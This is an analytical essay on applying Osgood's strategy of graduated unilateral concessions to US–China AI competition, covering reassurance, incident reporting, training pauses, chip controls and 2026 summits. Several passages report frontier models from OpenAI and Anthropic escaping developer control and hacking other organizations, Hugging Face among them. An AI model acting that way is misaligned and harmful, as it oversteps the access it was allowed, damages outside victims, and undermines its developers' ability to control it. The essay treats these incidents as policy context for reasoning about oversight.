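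Reassuring a rival is easier if the rival is unsure that it faces a threat. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that Washington would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it against China. The chance of all three is 12.5 percent. If a preventive war would be a tenth as bad for Beijing as subjugation, Beijing has reason to attack when that chance is above 10 percent. Washington can bring it below that threshold without proving its good intentions, because lowering the last estimate from 50 to 30 percent reduces the combined chance to 7.5 percent.

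Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, none of which would be enough alone. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could require earlier notice of covert operations and close the exemptions that keep most of its members from learning about secret weapons programs. Most of these steps would do the United States little harm if China ignored them, and they would leave American forces intact, as Osgood required. But announcing new rules for AI weapons could make the Chinese government think such weapons are coming, and frighten it rather than reassure it.

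Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would give a rival firmer protection. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. This resembles the exchange of hostages among ancient despots, which Schelling admired. Patell and Guest concede that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

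### A security base for AI

Osgood thought governments could take risks for peace because their nuclear forces would survive a mistake. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, looks for something similar in AI. He is responding to a 2025 proposal that states should deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. He thinks neither side could know when to strike, or cripple the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

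He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Washington would also give public assurances and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others. It would watch foreign progress closely, keep investing in AI and, most important, make the country hard to cripple by dispersing and protecting data centers, strengthening computer security, and preparing essential services to run in a degraded state. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, similarly propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

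Resilience would make it safer to concede first, and most resilience measures threaten nobody, like the bars on the householder's windows in Jervis's account of the security dilemma. Investment is different, because if a government promises restraint while spending heavily to stay ahead, Beijing could easily conclude that it is simply racing. Mazarr's plan might therefore prevent a war over AI without slowing the competition.

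He is hopeful partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment when one side can seize control. If he is right, the contest has no obvious last round, where the chance to defect without retaliation would undermine cooperation.

### Proposals from Washington and Beijing

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University's center for international security and strategy, makes the case for small steps from the Chinese side. She thinks a sweeping agreement may be unrealistic because the two governments trust each other so little. The language of a race worsens this mistrust, since each side reads the other's precautions as strategic moves and anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be giving up an advantage. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, likewise call the "AI race" a misnomer.

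Xiao suggests exchanges on AI safety testing, exercises that rehearse AI accidents, talks about terminology, and a way to communicate when nobody knows who caused an incident. A malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and it would act so fast that officials would have little time to find out which it was. A government that reports its own accidents promptly therefore protects itself even if its rival never does the same.

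The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, published proposals for talks between the United States and China planned for September 2026. They included an emergency line for AI, a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on slowing development, a joint commitment to publish safety research, and a statement by the two presidents. Most of these need both governments, but the center also makes a case for unilaterally publishing research on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend) and on keeping AI under human control. If Chinese developers used American methods, their models would be less likely to escape control, and Americans would be safer too. The benefit could be greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The center does not extend this argument to other American technology.

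Chinese state television had meanwhile set two conditions for talks. Washington should separate real security threats from ordinary competition, and it should prove that its rules bind its own companies. The center thinks the United States had mostly met the second condition. The government had kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and gotten OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. But the federal rules were secret, and Washington had restricted its own companies more tightly than Chinese ones without publicly presenting this as restraint or inviting a reply. Osgood had criticized the gestures of the 1950s for the same mistake.

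### Judging the possible steps

The table applies Osgood's tests to six steps that a government might take or require of its companies. The ratings are rough because nobody has measured how a rival would respond.

| Step | Cost if unanswered | Can the rival see it? | Can it be reversed? | Fair answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Low, and possibly a net gain | Yes | No | Comparable research, or safer open-weight models |
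| Reporting incidents | Low to moderate: embarrassment and clues for attackers | Only what the reports include | Only for future reports | Reports of similar seriousness |
| Publishing test results | Low to moderate: reveals strengths and weaknesses | Yes, and it can repeat tests on models it can use | Only for future results | Results for its own best models |
| Delaying a release | Moderate: lost sales and customers | Yes, but not use inside the company | Yes, apart from the lost time | A similar delay, or more testing before release |
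| Capping a training run | High if the lead is small | Hardly, without inspection | Yes, apart from the lost time | A cap that both sides can check |
| Easing an export control | High if the chips help the rival catch up | Yes | Only for future sales | Openness about how it uses the chips |

Safety research and incident reports suit the opening rounds. They are weak evidence of good intentions, because an ambitious government could publish them too, but they give the rival useful information even if it distrusts the sender. Test results are riskier to share than they seem, because Beijing might respond to evidence that a model can break into protected networks either by being more careful or by building such a model itself.

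A rival can easily see a delayed release, but the developer can still use the model internally to build its successor. This may matter more than public use, because many developers fear that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow. A cap on training would address that danger more directly, so it would be the most persuasive step, but it would also be the hardest to observe. Rivals could usually see that an air base had closed, but they would have to take a training cap largely on trust. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret projects might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

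Unilateral steps also accumulate. Suppose the United States is 26 weeks ahead and each unanswered delay lasts six weeks while China keeps working. After four delays, the lead is down to two weeks. A missile cut leaves a minimum force in place, but nobody has established how small an AI lead can safely become, or whether a country needs one at all. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary that the balance of power would be safer if both superpowers obtained transformative AI at around the same time, in which case losing a lead would matter less.

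Beijing regards American export controls on chips as an attempt to hold China back, so easing them would offer something it clearly wants. The record of the nuclear initiatives suggests that a concession's value to the other side matters more than its size. But chips add to the buyer's power and cannot be recalled, unlike a radar warning, which could be switched off. Washington could limit the risk by approving small batches only after Beijing had reciprocated several safer steps.

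### An announcement, an answer and a second step

Suppose that on 1 February the president announces that the United States will begin publishing reports of serious AI incidents on 1 March. An incident is serious if a frontier model acts outside its developer's control, as models at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 when they hacked other organizations. Developers must give their records to a government institute within 14 days. Outside auditors check the records, and the institute publishes an account that omits anything useful to attackers. The president invites Beijing to respond however it sees fit. The first report appears on time and describes an embarrassing failure at an American company.

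In May, Beijing publishes an account of an accident at a Chinese laboratory and says that Chinese developers will test their next open-weight models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. The reply is a different kind of step but a comparable one, since both governments have exposed their companies to criticism.

Washington now takes a larger step. It announces that, from September, American developers will wait 60 days after training a new frontier model before using it to build a better one. Chinese scientists may examine records of how the developers used their chips during the wait. A government rushing for a decisive advantage would be giving up the time it most needed, so this step is much better evidence of intentions than an incident report. If Beijing adopts a similar waiting period, the two governments can negotiate common rules for checking compliance.

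If Beijing does not answer the first report, Washington keeps publishing reports and takes another step of similar size, such as releasing its research on controlling AI, but does not begin the 60-day wait. If Chinese hackers exploit a published report, the institute keeps publishing but can hold back technical details until developers have fixed the weakness.

### What companies have promised

A company that slows down has no army to protect it, and its nearest rivals may be in the same city. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the American government to support international tools for slowing AI development. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

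Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came close to promising a pause of its own in its 2023 safety policy, which required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. The company had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and it did so in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the update the policy's most significant so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

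The companies' later proposals also depend on mutual action. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist called for coordination to slow down as needed. Such a mechanism may be hard to make lawful, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Governments do not face this difficulty, and a company that acts alone avoids it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, and that their plans relied on mutual action and, to some extent, on regulation.

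Companies have paused work without waiting for their rivals. After the hacking incidents, OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused work on unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. These pauses show that a leading company can survive a pause of a few weeks. However, they were repairs rather than initiatives in Osgood's sense, because neither company was inviting its competitors to do the same.

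Anthropic came closer to GRIT on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks, according to the Chinese technology outlet InfoQ (2026). It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to improve later ones. Amodei wanted regulators to require 60 to 90 days, but thought 14 would be enough to prevent a new model from immediately being used to develop its successor.

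OpenAI responded within hours by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry, but a proposal is a smaller concession than a six-week delay. Osgood would have waited for a concession of similar size before taking a larger step. It is also unclear which company went first. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer, and OpenAI had published a new safety framework on 18 November. Many of the public comments that InfoQ quotes dismissed both companies' announcements as self-serving, much as Osgood's psychology would predict, though these comments came from users, not rival laboratories.

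*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's account of his "Race to the Top" strategy. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. A rival can therefore reciprocate to keep its staff, without believing that Anthropic means well. This gives companies a route to reciprocation that the superpowers lacked, although it probably works better for practices that are easy to adopt than for long delays. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which draws other companies into the race.

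A company's actions may also influence governments. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw Google DeepMind's work as an extension of American state power, so Beijing might take a delay at Anthropic as a sign of what Washington intends. However, Amodei's message to Beijing is mixed. He argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, but in the same essay he supports three bills meant to help restrain China. Osgood would have expected the bills to undo much of the goodwill the delay might earn.

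## The case against unilateral restraint in AI competition

At a public event on 8 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in AI development. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quoted him while urging the United States to raise the subject in the talks he was about to lead with Beijing. President Donald Trump also resisted calls to slow down because he thought slowing would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026).

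Bessent's argument against pausing relies on China's refusal to pause, which implies that he might pause if China would. Those are the preferences of the Stag Hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, Washington would do better to race whatever Beijing did, so China's plans would be irrelevant. The Center for American Progress also noticed this opening for a mutual pause, though it allowed that Washington might still refuse. Eight days after Bessent's remark, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China.

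Trump's position is harder for a supporter of GRIT to answer. On the morning of his summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). If both governments really prefer unrestrained competition, they have the "deadlock" preferences that Downs and Rocke described, and GRIT cannot work.

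But Trump is a poor authority on what China wants. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always stay under human control. The Center for American Progress suggests Xi has a selfish reason to mean it. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory rushing to please investors. If the United States slowed those laboratories, it would address that fear directly.

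Bessent was also rejecting a full pause, whereas GRIT begins with much smaller steps. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council in September that his company had slowed development before and would do so again. Roytburg thinks this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race. Altman's statement shows that the first steps are possible, but it does not refute Bessent, because a few weeks' delay at one company is much less than a national pause.

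### Restraint that a rival cannot see

An atmospheric nuclear test spreads fallout that other countries can collect, so in 1963 neither superpower could have broken its promise in secret for long. Training an AI model leaves no such trace, and from outside, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A government could announce a halt, keep training, and be well ahead by the time anyone found out.

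Any untrustworthy government would also announce a halt that nobody could check, so by Kydd's reasoning Beijing would learn nothing from such an announcement by the United States, even if it were sincere.

The natural reply is to begin with steps whose results other governments can see. An open-weight model is especially easy to check, because a suspicious government can download it and run its own tests. However, models that a company uses only internally would stay hidden.

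The test ban moved nuclear testing underground. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing exchanged concessions only on released models, developers might release less and compete just as hard in their laboratories.

### A contest that could end

The last-round problem is more serious for AI than it was for missiles, because some officials and developers expect the winner of the race to gain a decisive advantage. A country that had lost for good could no longer punish its rival for cheating.

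How much this matters depends on how soon the contest might end and how large the prize is. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint can survive if the chance that the contest ends within the year is below about 44 percent. If racing alone is worth 20 instead of 5, because the winner gains lasting control, that chance has to be below about 0.6 percent, and very few governments could be that sure of having another round.

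The size of the prize therefore weakens the case for GRIT more than the date of the breakthrough does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the size of the prize, arguing that the winner of a hurried race shares in its dangers and may not dominate anyone. Mazarr expects many uneven advances, which would also make a sudden end to the race less likely. If they are right, restraint is safer than the 0.6 percent figure suggests. But a government that wrongly expects to win everything next year will ignore small concessions just as readily as one that is right to expect it.

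In May, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On his account, a country that gives up its lead removes its rival's reason to negotiate. Shultz had made much the same argument about missiles in Europe.

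### Many developers and permanent releases

Osgood wrote about two governments, each of which controlled its own weapons. Frontier AI has several American and Chinese developers, and a concession by one may achieve little unless all the others follow. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of reciprocating, the chance that all of them do is about 33 percent with five rivals and about 11 percent with ten.

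Real companies watch one another rather than deciding independently, and a government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory. Washington has done this only in part. Its framework for new models exempted Chinese open-weight models, and American technology companies objected strongly when the administration considered acting against those models, according to the Center for American Progress. Some of the companies that would have to restrain themselves also depend on products from developers that have not restrained themselves.

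Open-weight developers create a further difficulty, because one release could undo years of restraint by everyone else. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Unlike someone with a bomb design, who still needs plutonium, someone with the weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it.

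This objection is weaker if Chinese companies "distill" American models, as American officials allege. Distilling means training a new model on an existing model's answers, so an American company that delayed a release would also delay its imitators. If half of a Chinese developer's progress depended on distilling, a six-week delay would shorten the American lead by about three weeks. This applies only to models that the public would otherwise have been able to use, and nobody has measured how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on distilling.

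Holding models back can also hurt defenders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to fight the attack with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open model from China instead. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but the episode shows that a government can misjudge which releases make others safer. Osgood did not face this problem with bombers, because grounding them did not deprive their potential targets of a means of defence.

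### How much changes during a wait

METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so a government that waited six months for its rival to respond might find that the rival's models could complete tasks of about 86 hours.

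The delays in the nuclear cases show what Osgood's patience could mean at this speed.

| Wait in the nuclear cases | Length | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev's answer to Bush, 1991 | 8 days | 5 percent |
| Khrushchev's acceptance of a limited test ban after Kennedy's speech, 1963 | 22 days | 15 percent |
| NATO's first response to Soviet troop cuts, 1989 | Between five and six months | About threefold |
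| Soviet test halt that Washington never matched, 1985–1987 | 19 months | About 39-fold |

METR's tasks are mostly software, so a threefold rise in the length of tasks a model can do is not a threefold rise in power, and it does not necessarily give the model's owner a stronger army. The objection that concessions lose time applies to steps that stop work, such as a cap on training. A government that publishes incident reports can keep developing AI while it waits for a rival to respond.

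Even those steps can be short. At METR's rate, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised to try corresponds to about 9 percent growth, and a six-week delay to about 30 percent. But faster progress in the models does not make officials decide faster. A frightened government could take months to answer, and by then the side that made the concession could be far behind. This is a good reason to prefer, for any step that halts development, Schelling's rule that a government continues a measure only while the other side matches it.

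### Agreement before restraint

Some people who want to slow AI down think unilateral steps are the wrong way to do it. The main alternative is a verified agreement that binds the leading countries before any of them holds back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.) describes one drafted in 2025 by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI.

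Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, well below what the leading models of 2023 used. Members would move all but small groups of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues make verification central because they assume the parties do not trust each other.

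This plan avoids several of the problems above. Inspectors could see what a rival cannot see from outside, and members would hold back at the same time, so none would fall behind while waiting for the others to reciprocate. The plan also fits MIRI's view of the danger, because if any superintelligence built too early might kill everyone, it does little good for the most careful country to stop while others continue.

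A treaty has the same weakness that stopped the Geneva talks in 1960, when neither side would give anything up until the other had signed. Scher and colleagues think their plan is technically feasible but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Delay is also a bigger problem for a treaty than for a small unilateral step. The test ban talks began in 1958 and produced a partial treaty in 1963. At METR's rate, even three years would bring ten doublings in the length of tasks models can complete, roughly a thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but an agreement designed for today's models could be out of date before anyone signed it.

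A government could use unilateral steps to prepare for verification. It might open one of its data centers to foreign inspectors and let them test ways of telling training from ordinary use. The inspectors would learn something useful even if their government never reciprocated.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a middle course to the Security Council in September. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Like Osgood, Amodei would begin with the easy cases and leave intrusive inspection until later, but no country would have to go first.

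### The incident channel

Washington and Beijing took a small step of this kind within weeks of Bessent's remark. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks had left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal.

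It accepted within the week. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry had confirmed both and that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

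Like the hotline of 1963, the channel costs little and restricts neither country's programs. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), Bessent said in November the dialogue would also let the two governments exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but it included no commitment to slow development.

This agreement was negotiated, so it is not an initiative in Osgood's sense. Washington offered to share information if Beijing did the same, and gave up nothing first. Beijing's quick answer is encouraging, but the two governments had been discussing guardrails since their Beijing summit in May. Bessent could credit the American lead for China's interest, while a supporter of GRIT could credit a shared fear of accidents. The agreement fits both explanations, because a government worried about its rival's lead or about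 accidents would want to know when its rival's AI had gone wrong.

### Chip controls and the Shenzhen summit

China's next move, on 16 October, was to propose export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Other countries would benefit if the controls kept dangerous systems from people who would misuse them. But the draft exempted technology already public through open-source releases and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it would do little about open-source releases, which nobody can withdraw. Beijing also did not present the controls as a concession or invite Washington to respond.

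One month later, the United States tightened its own controls. On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips to data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where Chinese companies use them to train models, according to *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule that requires licenses for five more countries. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) notes that it also gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

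Xi had made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September, and the rule did nearly the opposite. The administration was divided over how to regulate these sales, and its officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Osgood would have objected to the mixed message. A supporter of the rule could answer that Washington had offered no concession on chips, so the rule contradicted nothing it had said. The licenses might help a later agreement, since inspectors would need to know where the chips were.

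The leaders met in Shenzhen three days later anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi returned the reception he had received in Washington by greeting Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Etzioni would have counted the welcome as a reciprocated friendly gesture, but it did not affect either country's AI.

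More important, Bessent said after the summit that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This too was a joint promise, and neither side could easily check whether the other was keeping it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on basic safety rules, but it is a weaker source, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" is too loose to commit either government to much.

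As in 1963, mixed signals did not prevent a small agreement. It is impossible to tell whether Xi would have offered more without the chip rule. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that analysts thought Trump had gained little from three summits that year while Xi had strengthened his position. Trump faced that criticism after making almost no concessions, so a president who made a series of unanswered concessions would have trouble defending them.

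### Moonshot's step

The 2026 event that looks most like a unilateral Chinese concession came from a company, Moonshot. It released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October after removing cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

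The company gave up some performance without a signed agreement. Because the weights are public, other developers can run hacking tests on the model, which partly answers the objection that restraint in AI is invisible. The step also matters to Bessent's argument because it shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes hold something back without waiting for an American developer to do so first.

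The concession was modest, though. The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, scoring 48 points above its 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of a possible 57.5-point gain. People who download the new model may be able to train some of the missing skill back in. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to act, because customers and governments may avoid a model with a reputation for helping criminals.

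Osgood would have wanted the company to present the removal as the first step in a series and invite its rivals to respond. The company did neither, and no rival is known to have responded.

| Event in 2026 | Unilateral? | Conciliatory? | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | No, the governments agreed on them | Yes | Beijing accepted Washington's proposal within a week |
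| China's draft export controls, October | Yes | No | No clear answer |
| Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material, October | Yes, but by a company | Partly | No known answer |
| American chip rule, November | Yes | No | Officials expected a Chinese response |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November | No, the leaders agreed on it | Yes | Joint promise |

None of the five was a unilateral initiative in Osgood's sense, so they don't test Bessent's claim about China. Washington could have tested it at little risk with the chip rule. Before leaving for Asia, Trump could have announced that the rule would take effect 60 days late and invited Beijing to respond however it chose, perhaps by disclosing how Chinese companies used the overseas chips. Those companies would have gained two months of computing, and his critics would have pointed to that risk. If Beijing had offered nothing,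 the rule would have taken effect after the 60 days.
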